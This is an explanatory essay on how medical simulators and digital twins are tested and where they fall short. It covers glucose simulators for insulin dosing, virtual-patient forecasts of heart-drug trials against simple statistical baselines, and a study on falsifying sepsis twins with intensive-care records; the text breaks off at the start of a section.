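Glucose is unusually well suited to simulation. Physiologists already understood the main processes well enough to write equations for them, and a sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so wrong predictions can be detected within hours. The logs are also better than most medical records in that they include the readings an automatic controller uses to set doses. But they often omit the wearer's reasons for a decision, such as taking less insulin because of a planned run.

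Correcting the simulator took years. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* notes that the first version underestimated how often glucose falls too low. Experiments on people had shown that insulin increases glucose uptake more strongly once glucose is low, but the original equations left this out. The 2013 version multiplies insulin's action by a factor that grows as glucose drops from its normal level to 60 mg/dl. It also adds glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release glucose when glucose is low.

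To test the new factor, Dalla Man and colleagues used data from 32 people with diabetes in whom researchers had deliberately lowered glucose to 50 mg/dl. They put the factor into a simpler model, fitted it to the readings above 60 mg/dl, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as they had expected from a model that left out the body's defences against low glucose. This is a fairly weak test, since many wrong models would also have predicted values that were too low.

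The equations still gave the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner (*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*). Real people respond differently over the day, and their glucose often rises before dawn. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added both effects in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* and extended the simulator's range from a single meal to a single day. These changes came ten years after the FDA's decision, although a human experiment in this field can take as little as a day.

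### Controllers in real patients

The first human trials began in April 2008 in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier, with a controller that engineers had designed entirely in the simulator. An early comparison suggested that the simulator reproduced some of what happens in real patients. Kovatchev's team simulated an older kind of controller, called PID, which reacts to the current glucose level and its recent changes. It gave too much insulin after meals and caused low glucose a few hours later, as had happened in an earlier trial in people. The team also simulated model-predictive control, which uses a model of the patient to predict the effects of possible doses and chooses among them. This generally avoided the lows, though the team acknowledged that a better-tuned PID controller might have done so too.

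*Diabetes Technology*, a review from 2012, describes promising results from several hospital trials between 2008 and 2011. In most of these trials, automatic control kept glucose in the target range for longer than ordinary pump treatment did, caused fewer lows and worked better overnight. A larger trial tested two controllers on 38 patients at three centres, again with good results. These trials support automatic control more than they support the simulator, because they compared treatments rather than checking the simulator's predictions against patients' results.

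One group that ran its own trials found the simulator of limited use for design. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* explains that the FDA had accepted the simulator only at the population level, while the group cared most about the extreme patients for whom its controller failed. The simulator helped with regulators but was "not particularly useful in fine-tuning". A simulator can match a population's average and spread without including a virtual patient who resembles a particular difficult case.

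### Tuning each patient's settings on a digital twin

One remedy is to fit the simulator to each patient. *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2016) did this with a day of data per patient and found that insulin sensitivity varied over the day in every patient but followed no common pattern. That is a good reason to fit patients individually, but it also means that a fitted simulator can go out of date.

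Kovatchev's team used digital twins in a trial of 72 adults with type 1 diabetes who used Control-IQ, a commercial artificial pancreas. The trial ran from January 2023 to September 2024 and appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Wearers of such systems still have to adjust settings such as the background insulin rate and the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. According to UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins*, most users improve at first and then level off with 70 to 75 percent of their time in the target glucose range.

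In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, each participant went through three periods in a randomly assigned order.

| Treatment | Length | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ as usual | 2 weeks | First | Last |
| Control-IQ with feedback on glucose patterns and risks | 4 weeks | Second | Second |
| The same feedback, plus new settings every two weeks and a digital twin | 16 weeks | Last | First |

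In the longest period, software suggested new settings every two weeks. Before changing the pump's settings, participants could also replay their own data on the twin with different settings to see what would probably have happened.

Time in range rose from 72 to 77 percent, or 72 more minutes a day. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, fell from 6.8 to 6.6 percent. UVA School of Medicine's *Center for Diabetes Technology Researchers Highlight Human-Machine Collaboration for Diabetes Management* (2026) adds that HbA1c fell by up to 1.2 percent among participants who started with higher levels. Some of that fall was probably due to chance, since people with an unusually high first reading tend to have a lower second one.

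The gain is useful, particularly for people who already had an artificial pancreas, but its cause is hard to identify because participants received the twin and the suggested settings together. *From narratives to numbers and back* attributes the gain to the adjustments that people made after experimenting with their twins, but the automatic suggestions may account for most of it. A comparison group whose settings were adjusted every two weeks by a doctor or a simple formula would have shown whether the twin was necessary, but the trial did not include one.

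The periods also differed greatly in length. Two weeks of ordinary use is a short baseline for time in range and far too short for HbA1c to settle. Participants in the second group reached their ordinary period only after 16 weeks of tuning, and they may have kept what they had learned, which would make the measured benefit too small. Participants knew which treatment they were receiving. They all came from one centre, at the university that had developed the system, and BiotechHunter's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System* lists the pump's manufacturer, Tandem, as a collaborator. The trial excluded anyone who had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the previous year, so its results may not apply to the people at greatest risk.

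The method limits model exploitation. The twin influenced only a few settings, and the existing controller continued to determine doses from moment to moment. The software proposed changes every two weeks, so a bad setting would affect real glucose readings long before the next proposal. This is close to Sutton's loop of practising in a model and correcting it from experience, but each round takes two weeks instead of the five years a heart trial takes.

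### Forecasts and doses

In a 2026 lecture, Kovatchev proposed replacing metabolic equations with AI trained on data. More than 1.4 million people now produce glucose and insulin records every five minutes, according to UVA School of Medicine. A neural network trained on these records could learn effects of sleep, stress or habit that nobody has written into an equation.

A neural network trained on patient logs could learn the wrong effect of insulin. People take insulin when they eat, so glucose often rises after a dose in the logs. If meal records are incomplete, the network could forecast these rises well and still predict that a larger dose would raise glucose further. The Virginia and Padova equations rule out this error because more insulin always increases glucose uptake and reduces the liver's glucose output in them. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* argues that developers should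 test whether a patient's neural twin responds plausibly to insulin and carbohydrate before anyone uses it to try out doses. Its tests use constraints from physiology, so checking data-driven twins would still require some physiological knowledge.

### Reinforcement learning in the simulator

Reinforcement learning gives the simulator a harder job than tuning a few settings, because the algorithm can search through every possible way of dosing. *GUIDE* (2026) notes that researchers develop and evaluate most such algorithms for insulin in the Virginia and Padova simulator. The following studies all tested their policies on virtual patients only:

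- *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) used nine virtual people, three from each age group.
- *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) trained policies on logged data from 30 virtual patients.
- *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) learned from demonstrations by a PID controller, then adapted the policy to the parts of their history that users marked as preferable.
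- *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combined reinforcement learning with model-predictive control and tested the result on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children.

The 2022 study used simulated logs partly so that the researchers could measure the trained policy's true performance, as in the sepsis experiment with simulated patients. But this means the same equations produce both the training data and the test. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) trained on 18 virtual patients and kept six others for the final test. Testing on new patients prevents a policy from succeeding merely because it suits the patients it trained on, but it cannot show whether the policy exploits an error in the equations, because all 30 virtual patients share them.

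A policy could exploit an error like the 2008 version's underestimate of low glucose. Suppose the reward is time in range. More aggressive dosing reduces the time above 180 mg/dl but risks more time below 70. If the simulator makes the lows too rare, training will favor larger doses than real patients can safely take, and the virtual test patients will appear to tolerate them. A separate program that limits doses would help only if its designers did not use the same simulator to choose the limits.

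Some reinforcement learning methods for insulin dosing have been tested in people. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Insulin Recommendations and Therapy Outcomes* (2025) cites a proof-of-concept trial in type 2 diabetes by Wang and colleagues. In type 1 diabetes, Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a crossover trial with 16 participants that began in February 2025. The trial compares an existing controller with and without an added component, trained by reinforcement learning, that gives priming doses. Like the twin trial, it adds the learned component to a controller that already works, which limits the harm from errors.

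### Exercise, illness and missed meals

The simulator leaves out some events in a real patient's day. It does not model physical activity, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out, although exercise can lower glucose sharply. The 2013 equations also have no term for illness, so a virtual patient never has a fever that makes the usual dose too small. A rival simulator does model physical activity. Its developers generated 99 virtual patients from data on 20 people who had followed various meal and exercise plans.

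The user of the simulator enters the times and sizes of meals, and can delete a meal after the insulin has been given to see how far glucose falls. The simulator cannot estimate how often such a fall would happen, because it does not model when people forget to eat, misjudge a portion or fail to tell the pump about a snack. *GUIDE* describes a reinforcement learning system, G2P2C, that tries to work without meal announcements by inferring meals from recent glucose and insulin data. Testing it requires realistic eating habits as well as realistic physiology.

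### From glucose to complications

None of these simulators predicts whether a patient will lose their sight or need dialysis. Doctors rely instead on evidence that better glucose control prevents complications, and this evidence is much stronger than the evidence for many other markers. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which *Diabetes Technology* cites, randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or conventional insulin treatment and followed them for an average of 6.5 years. HbA1c was about 7 percent with intensive treatment and 9 percent with conventional treatment. In the trial's 1993 results, intensive treatment delayed and slowed damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. It also made severe low glucose about three times as common, so lowering average glucose is not a sufficient goal.

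In the 1993 randomized trial, lowering HbA1c also reduced complications, whereas the lipoprotein(a) drug changed its marker without reducing heart attacks. This supports using glucose to compare treatments, but it doesn't establish how much a particular improvement would reduce complications. The twin trial's fall in HbA1c, 0.2 percentage points, was a tenth of the difference between the two groups in 1993, and it started from a level already slightly better than the intensive group's. The 1993 trial also predated continuous sensors, so the effect of an extra 72 minutes a day in range has to be inferred from the relation between time in range and HbA1c. Any effect on complications is probably small for people whose control is already this good, and measuring it would take thousands of patients and many years.

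## Virtual patients and the results of heart-drug trials

A cholesterol drug changes blood test results within weeks, but its effect on heart attacks takes years to measure. Since 2023, several teams have tried to forecast that effect by first simulating the trial on virtual patients. Results are now available from some of the real trials, and they show how much these forecasts add to what a cardiologist could have worked out on paper.

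### Hazard ratios and major adverse cardiovascular events

Heart trials usually count major adverse cardiovascular events, or MACE. The most common version includes death from cardiovascular causes, heart attack and stroke. Each patient is counted only once, when the first of these events happens. Other versions add operations to reopen blocked arteries or leave out some kinds of death, so two trials that both report MACE may have counted different events.

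The result is usually a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had an event have their first one, and the hazard ratio is that rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.75 means that events happen 25 percent less often among the people still at risk. If the ratio stays constant over time, the share of patients without an event follows

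$$S_{\text{drug}} = S_{\text{placebo}}^{\,\text{HR}}$$

VESALIUS-CV, a trial of the injected antibody evolocumab in 12,257 people who had never had a heart attack or stroke, illustrates both definitions. *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* (2025) reports a three-part event in 336 patients on the drug and 443 on placebo, for a hazard ratio of 0.75 (95 percent interval 0.65 to 0.86). By five years, 8.0 percent of the placebo group had had an event, leaving 0.92 without one. Raising 0.92 to the power 0.75 gives 0.939, so the formula gives 6.1 percent for the drug group, compared with the 6.2 percent observed. About 56 people would have to take evolocumab for five years to prevent one first event. The hazard ratio was 0.81 when operations to restore blood flow were also counted.

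### SIRIUS, from injection to heart attack

SIRIUS is a simulated trial of inclisiran, the twice-yearly injection that ORION-4 tested on real patients. *In-silico trial emulation to predict the cardiovascular protection of new lipid-lowering drugs* (Angoulvant, Granjeon-Noriot and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The team consisted of French doctors, the modelling company Novadiscovery and employees of Novartis, which sells the drug.

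The simulator is mechanistic. Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant, in *Modélisation in silico et prédiction du risque cardiovasculaire*, describe three linked models, which together form this chain:

1. Inclisiran stops the liver from making PCSK9, a protein that destroys the receptors that take LDL cholesterol out of the blood.
2. With more receptors left, LDL cholesterol falls. The model calculates its new level along with those of other blood fats.
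3. Fatty plaques in the arteries of the heart, neck and legs grow more slowly and become less likely to rupture.
4. Fewer ruptures mean fewer heart attacks, fewer strokes from blocked arteries and fewer emergencies in the legs.

Cardiovascular death is an exception because SIRIUS predicts it with a separate statistical survival model, not directly from the equations for plaque (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*).

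The modellers drew each virtual patient's characteristics from distributions in published studies. They copied every patient, gave one copy inclisiran and the other a placebo, and followed both for five years. Real trials need thousands of patients partly because the two groups always differ by chance. Here the two copies start out identical, so any difference in their outcomes comes from the simulated drug.

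Before running these simulations, the modellers had calibrated the model, which means adjusting its numbers until it reproduces known results, and had validated it on other trials. The main trials they used were:

| Trial | Drug | Main result | Use in SIRIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOURIER | Evolocumab | Cardiovascular events | Calibration |
| ORION-10 | Inclisiran | LDL cholesterol | Calibration |
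| ODYSSEY OUTCOMES | Alirocumab | Cardiovascular events | Validation |
| ORION-11 | Inclisiran | LDL cholesterol | Validation |

All three drugs act on PCSK9, so the validation shows that a model fitted to one PCSK9 drug can reproduce the effect of another, which is what someone forecasting inclisiran needs. It gives little information about drugs that work in other ways. The results of ODYSSEY OUTCOMES had also been public since 2018, so the modellers knew them, even though they did not fit the model to them.

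The team has accurately predicted one trial result before it was known. A recalibrated version of the model predicted that enlicitide, a PCSK9 drug in tablet form, would lower LDL cholesterol by 54.5 percent. The trial, reported in November 2025, found 55.8 percent. Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant call this a major argument for the model's credibility. The match is good evidence for the first two steps of the chain, but it doesn't test the other two, which take years and are the reason for having a simulator.

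### The forecast for inclisiran

The forecast is older than the result by a comfortable margin. A copy of the registry entry, BiotechHunter's *In Silico Study Assessing the Impact of Inclisiran*, dates the simulation from 3 November to 15 December 2023, and a journal published the predictions in 2025. The 204,691 virtual patients had an average age of 62.5, and 82 percent had already had a heart attack. All took a strong statin, the standard cholesterol drug. Inclisiran lowered their LDL cholesterol by 49.7 percent on average, with these predicted effects over five years:

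| Outcome | Predicted reduction |
|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal ischemic stroke | 25.2% |
| Heart attacks, fatal or not | 34.8% |
| Ischemic strokes, fatal or not | 26.0% |
| Major events in the limbs | 34.1% |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 7.1% |

A forecast like this needs an interval. The usual 95 percent confidence interval measures how far a result might be off because a trial enrolled a limited number of people. A modeller can shrink it to almost nothing by simulating two million patients instead of 200,000, without reducing the model's errors. Angoulvant and Bejan Angoulvant therefore recommend prediction intervals, which cover both the variation between virtual patients and the uncertainty in the model itself. But they give their own main forecasts as single percentages, so it's unclear whether a real reduction of 18 percent would count for or against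 the model.

SIRIUS also compared inclisiran with other drugs. It predicted an 18 percent lower hazard of a three-part event with inclisiran than with ezetimibe, an older tablet. It predicted almost no difference from evolocumab, with 12.5 percent of virtual patients having an event on inclisiran and 12.4 percent on evolocumab. Nobody is likely to test the evolocumab prediction directly, because if about an eighth of patients have an event, a real trial would need around 95,000 people to reliably detect a 5 percent difference in hazard. Simulation is attractive for comparisons that need such large trials, but this prediction adds less than it appears to. The model was bound to produce similar results for the two drugs, because both lower LDL cholesterol by about the same amount in it and their simulated benefit comes from that reduction.

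### ORION-4 and the missing number

On 23 November 2026, Novartis announced that inclisiran had reduced cardiovascular events in ORION-4. A month earlier, the review *Precision Medicine in Acute Coronary Syndromes* had still warned that the drug's effect on LDL cholesterol "should not be equated with demonstrated cardiovascular-event reduction". The announced result provided that demonstration and matched the direction SIRIUS had predicted.

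The direction of the effect was not hard to predict, though, because FOURIER and ODYSSEY OUTCOMES had already shown fewer events with two other PCSK9 drugs. The size of the effect would be a better test, but HCPLive reports that Novartis withheld the hazard ratio, its confidence interval and the absolute difference in risk. Novartis did describe the result as significant. But if 15 percent of the placebo group had an event, any hazard ratio below about 0.92 would have been statistically significant in a trial this large. The announcement is therefore as compatible with a 10 percent reduction as with the 25 percent that SIRIUS predicted.

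Even the full results, due in the first half of 2027, will not be exactly comparable with the forecast. ORION-4 counts deaths from coronary heart disease instead of all cardiovascular deaths, and it adds urgent operations to reopen the heart's arteries. In VESALIUS-CV, adding a broader group of operations raised the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.81. Some ORION-4 patients also did not take a strong statin, although one secondary result covers those who did. VICTORION-2 PREVENT, a second inclisiran trial due to report in 2027, enrolled only people on strong statins and may be a closer match.

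Real patients also stop treatment, and some in the placebo group start other cholesterol drugs. Balmus and colleagues note that simulated trials generally leave out factors such as missed doses and dosing errors. If these factors shrank the difference in LDL cholesterol between the groups by 15 percent, a true hazard ratio of 0.75 would appear as about 0.78. Novartis has not released the LDL results of ORION-4. With them, the modellers could enter the reduction that patients actually achieved and test the later steps of the chain separately. If the forecast was wrong, they could also tell whether the error came from predicting cholesterol or from predicting heart attacks based on cholesterol.

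The prediction for cardiovascular death will remain almost untested. If 5 percent of the placebo group died of cardiovascular causes and inclisiran reduced the hazard by exactly 7 percent, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio would still run from about 0.81 to 1.07, which includes both no effect and a reduction of nearly a fifth.

### What a calculator would have predicted

A forecast can be accurate without its simulator being useful, if a much simpler method would have given the same answer. Cholesterol drugs have an unusually good simple method. In 2010, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools data from statin trials, estimated that each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL cholesterol (38.7 mg/dl) lowers the rate of major vascular events by 22 percent. The rule is

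$$\text{HR} = 0.78^{\,\Delta/38.7}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in LDL cholesterol between the two groups in mg/dl. In the SIRIUS comparison with ezetimibe, inclisiran took the typical virtual patient from 91 mg/dl to 48. Entering that difference of 43 gives a hazard ratio of 0.76, or 24 percent fewer events, against 25 percent from the simulator.

The early inclisiran trials gave almost the same figure. They were designed to measure cholesterol, but investigators also recorded heart attacks and strokes. The pooled hazard ratio over 18 months was 0.75, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.94. If ORION-4 also finds 0.75, its interval will be roughly 0.69 to 0.82. That result would confirm the simulator, the formula and the early trials equally well.

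The estimated benefit is larger in patient records. A study reported by AJMC (2026) matched people who took inclisiran with similar people on standard treatment and found a hazard ratio of 0.67 after one year. This effect is larger than expected this early, since evolocumab reduced events in the three-part composite outcome by only 16 percent in the first year of FOURIER. The people who received a new injection may have been healthier or under closer care in ways the records did not show. SIRIUS avoids this kind of confounding when it compares its virtual patients, but its calibration depends on the quality of the studies behind it.

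### A forecast of VESALIUS-CV, published afterwards

A preprint by Perlman, Goldstein and colleagues, dated 26 August 2026, reports a more precise success. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) describes the simulator as a hybrid that learned from individual patients' records and from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about drugs and how they relate to each other. The simulator generated two virtual groups for VESALIUS-CV and predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 at 54 months, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.87. The trial's actual hazard ratio was 0.75.

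The main difficulty is that VESALIUS-CV appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 8 November 2025, more than nine months before the preprint. Yesil Science calls the model "locked" and says it ran the simulation before the results became public, but cites no registration or dated file that would let an outsider confirm this. A team can easily provide such proof by computing a hash of its forecast, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and publishing that code before the trial results come out. Anyone can then check the file against the code. Without such proof, readers have to trust that the researchers made no adjustments after November 2025. Even well-meaning researchers who had seen the result might have stopped adjusting sooner when the model gave 0.78 than when it gave 0.95.

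Even if the model was locked before the results were known, its forecast still has to beat simpler ones. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that LDL cholesterol in VESALIUS-CV fell by roughly 55 percent, to about 45 mg/dl. The starting level was 122 mg/dl, so the 55 percent is presumably a comparison with placebo, which implies a level of about 100 mg/dl in the placebo group and a difference of 55 mg/dl. FOURIER, which had tested the same drug in people with existing heart disease, found a difference of 56 mg/dl and a hazard ratio of 0.80 for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke. The reduction in risk in FOURIER grew from 16 percent in the first year to 25 percent after that. Applying those two figures to a trial with 4.6 years of follow-up gives a hazard ratio of about 0.77.

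| Forecast for VESALIUS-CV | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Statin rule, from the difference in LDL cholesterol | 0.70 |
| Same as FOURIER | 0.80 |
| FOURIER, allowing for the longer follow-up | 0.77 |
| Perlman and colleagues | 0.78 |
| Observed | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.86) |

Every forecast in the table is inside the observed interval. The trial's standard error is about 0.05, so it could not have distinguished between 0.77, 0.78 and 0.80. The calculation with 0.77 benefits from hindsight, since it's easy to choose a sensible adjustment when the answer is known, but the unadjusted FOURIER result misses by only 0.05. Yesil Science's statement that the AI "nailed the exact magnitude" credits the model with knowledge that anyone could have taken from a trial published in 2017. The patients in VESALIUS-CV differed in that they had not had a heart attack or stroke, and the model may have contributed something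 by allowing for that, but one trial isn't enough to show it.

### Twenty-two trials whose results were known

Perlman and colleagues also simulated 22 past trials, with 24 comparisons between treatments. The model's predictions of which comparisons would succeed had a precision of 0.79 and a sensitivity of 0.89. That is, 79 percent of the successes it predicted were real, and it caught 89 percent of the real successes. The two combine into an F1 score of 0.83:

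$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Interpreting this score requires knowing what share of the comparisons were successes, because the score does not count correctly predicted failures. A program that always predicts success has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision equal to that share. If 70 percent of the comparisons were successes, the program would score 0.82 without using any information about the drugs. If half were, it would score 0.67, and the model's 0.83 would be a substantial improvement.

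The model also scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a patient who had an event received a higher predicted risk than one who did not. A model can rank patients fairly well using only age, smoking and past heart attacks, so a simulator could score well on this measure while being wrong about whether a drug changes anyone's risk.

Testing on past trials also risks leaking the answers, as with the language models that had memorized published experiments. A drug database may include facts that researchers learned from those trials, such as which drugs doctors now recommend, and these facts would remain even if the trial results were removed.

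### Five correct forecasts out of six

BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, gave its forecasts to a news agency before the results were known. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters article from October 2026, the company shared its analyses of several prominent trials with Reuters in July and had been right about five of the six that had since reported:

- Novartis's del-desiran, for a rare muscular dystrophy, would show no significant benefit.
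- Wainua, a heart drug from AstraZeneca and Ionis, would show a weak one.
- Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab would fail.
- A melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck would succeed.
- Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine would succeed.

Someone who tossed a coin for each trial would get at least five of six right with probability

$$\frac{6 + 1}{2^6} = \frac{7}{64} \approx 11\%$$

because there are six ways to be wrong once and one way to be right every time. Eleven percent is low but not negligible, especially when several companies are selling forecasts. If ten of them tossed coins, the chance that at least one would have such a record is 69 percent, and that company would be the likeliest to appear in the news.

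Coin-tossing is also too low a baseline. About 12 percent of drug candidates eventually win approval, as KSL notes, but most of the others drop out before phase 3, the final stage of testing. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that about 58 percent of phase 3 programmes between 2011 and 2020 went on to an application for approval. A forecaster who always predicted success would therefore expect to be right about 58 percent of the time, and would have about a 20 percent chance of getting at least five of six trials right. An analyst who had read the earlier trials of each drug should do better. The next table gives the chances of getting at least five right for different levels of skill.

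| Accuracy on each trial | At least 5 of 6 correct | At least 9 of 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 1% |
| 60% | 23% | 5% |
| 70% | 42% | 15% |
| 80% | 66% | 38% |
| 90% | 89% | 74% |

BioinvestGPT's record is almost as consistent with a forecaster who is right 70 percent of the time as with one who is right 80 percent. The five correct forecasts included both successes and failures, which counts in the company's favor. If the weak result for Wainua counts as a failure, always predicting success would have gotten two or three of the six right, and always predicting failure three or four. The del-desiran forecast also went against the market. Novartis's chief executive had expected the drug's sales to peak at $5 billion a year, and Novartis's shares fell 11 percent when the trial failed.

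Forecasts in words are hard to score. "A weak clinical benefit" could describe a trial that barely reached statistical significance or one that barely missed it. A forecast stated as a hazard ratio with an interval, or as a probability of success, would be less ambiguous and make each trial more informative. For example, a company that gives del-desiran a 45 percent chance of success and another that gives it 5 percent both predict failure, but the second would score much worse if the drug succeeded.

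On 4 December 2026, Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026) reported that BioinvestGPT had published forecasts for ten more trials, by AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk and other Nordic companies, in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Industri*. These will be a better test than the first six, because readers know the full list in advance and the company can't leave its failures out of the count. Someone guessing by coin toss would get nine or ten right only about 1 percent of the time.

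### When the marker falls and the heart attacks don't

SIRIUS and the simple formula agree because they rely on the same fact, that lowering LDL cholesterol has prevented heart attacks in many earlier trials. A new drug's effect on events can be written as

$$\ln \text{HR} = -\beta\,\Delta + \delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far the drug lowers the marker, $\beta$ is the benefit per unit of reduction, and $\delta$ is everything the drug does by other routes. Early trials measure $\Delta$ in a few months. Forecasters estimate $\beta$ from older drugs, and usually set $\delta$ to zero because they have no data on it. Setting $\delta$ to zero is reasonable for a third injected drug against PCSK9, but that is also where a forecast is least needed.

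Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, which doctors then regarded as protective, by 72 percent and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25 percent. Patients in its large trial, ILLUMINATE, started with about 80 mg/dl of LDL cholesterol, so the statin rule predicts a hazard ratio of 0.88 from the LDL reduction alone. In 2007 the investigators reported a hazard ratio of 1.25 and a 58 percent higher death rate. The implied $\delta$ is 0.35, nearly three times the size of the expected benefit and in the opposite direction. The drug raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which probably accounts for at least part of the harm, and a simulator calibrated on statins would not have included these effects.

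For pelacarsen, the error was probably in $\beta$. No earlier outcome trial had tested a drug aimed at lipoprotein(a), so forecasters estimated the benefit largely from genetic studies. Cho, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Pelacarsen and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with High Lipoprotein(a)*, found events in 12.3 percent of patients on the drug and 12.1 percent on placebo over a median of 4.7 years. The hazard ratio was 1.02, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.15, which makes a reduction of more than 10 percent unlikely. The ratio was 1.00 among patients with the highest levels of lipoprotein(a), who should have benefited most.

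People who inherit low lipoprotein(a) have it all their lives, while the patients in the trial already had diseased arteries when they began treatment. Lipoprotein(a) may matter mainly in the decades before a first heart attack, or it may matter less than the genetic studies suggested. The builders of a mechanistic simulator would have had to assume one of these explanations. If they had taken the rate of plaque growth from the genetic studies, their forecast for pelacarsen could have been precise but wrong, even with a million virtual patients.

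Simulators can help predict side effects when the mechanism is known. Balmus and colleagues describe a study in which researchers simulated 62 drugs on 1,213 virtual heart cells to find which drugs cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The simulations were right about 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for experiments on rabbit hearts. Laboratories can measure how a drug affects the heart's ion channels before anyone takes it, so the data the simulator needed was available. By contrast, Yesil Science acknowledges that Perlman and colleagues' model cannot predict a side effect with no precedent in its database.

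These gaps become more serious when a company uses a simulator to choose between drugs. SIRIUS forecast one drug that Novartis had already developed, so nobody was searching for the drug with the highest score. But AI companies told Reuters that their simulations help drugmakers decide which programmes to continue and which rival firms to buy. If 60 percent of the comparisons in Perlman and colleagues' test were successes, the model's precision and sensitivity imply that it wrongly predicts success for about 36 percent of the drugs that fail. Among early candidates, of which perhaps 12 percent will work, only about a quarter of the drugs that a model with the same error rates predicted to succeed would do so. The false successes would tend to be drugs with excellent markers and an unknown harm, such as torcetrapib, which a company screening candidates for their effect on cholesterol in 2005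 would have ranked near the top.

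## Testing a sepsis digital twin against intensive-care records

Checking a simulator against hospital records is faster than waiting for a trial, because the records already contain the outcomes of many thousands of past treatments. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2023) proves that records alone cannot show that a simulator is right, although they can sometimes show that it is wrong. The paper tests the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Pulse's developers had checked it mainly against values from the medical literature and expert opinion.

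### What counts as a correct twin

Write $X_0$ for what the hospital records about a patient before the first treatment, and $a_{1:T}$ for a sequence of treatments over $T$ steps. $X_{1:T}(a_{1:T})$ stands for the readings the patient would have under that sequence, whether or not the patient actually received it. The twin's simulated readings, for a patient who starts at $x_0$, are $\hat X_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T})$. Cornish and colleagues call the twin interventionally correct if

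$$\hat X_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T}) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; X_{1:T}(a_{1:T}) \;\text{ given }\; X_0 = x_0$$

for every starting condition $x_0$ and every sequence $a_{1:T}$.

If a hospital gave the same sequence of treatments to everyone who arrived in the same recorded condition, the spread of their readings should match the spread over many runs of the twin. If 30 percent of those patients would die, then 30 percent of the runs should end in death, but the twin doesn't have to predict which patients will recover.

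The definition covers every treatment sequence, including those no doctor would choose. With 25 possible treatments an hour, there are 390,625 sequences in four hours. The definition is strict, but a policy search can try any of them. A twin that meets it also gives correct results for policies that react to the patient's readings along the way.

Even a correct twin can mislead a doctor who starts using it halfway through a patient's treatment. A colleague may have given the patient a high dose because of something that isn't in the records, such as mottled skin. The twin predicts the average course for everyone who would have had those readings on that dose, but this patient is probably sicker than the average for that group. Cornish and colleagues suggest testing a twin for this use by treating everything that has happened up to that point as the starting record.

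### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. It treated 700, of whom 420 survived, and left 300 untreated, of whom 150 survived. The hospital wants to know how many would have survived if it had treated everyone. The next table describes two worlds that would both produce these records.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients who survived | 420 of 700 | 420 of 700 |
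| Untreated patients who survived | 150 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Untreated patients who would have survived with treatment | 180 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Survival if the hospital had treated everyone | 60% | 42% |

In World A, the untreated patients would have responded to the treatment as the treated patients did. In World B, the doctors noticed signs that the treatment would kill certain patients, withheld it from them, and didn't write down why. The worlds differ only in the last two rows, which describe events that never happened, so no hospital could have recorded them.

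A twin that predicts 60 percent survival is correct in World A and wrong in World B. The two worlds have identical records, so any procedure that certified the twin in World A would also certify it in World B. Adding a million patients wouldn't help, because each would have an outcome for only one of the two options.

The general theorem is that if there is any chance that patients received something other than the sequence $a_{1:T}$, the distribution of the records does not determine the distribution of $X_{1:T}(a_{1:T})$. As in the example, the proof keeps every recorded outcome fixed and changes what would have happened under $a_{1:T}$ to patients who received something else. This can always be done in a way that changes the overall distribution. Statisticians know this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, but Cornish and colleagues think it is less familiar to people who build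 digital twins.

### Assumptions that would allow certification

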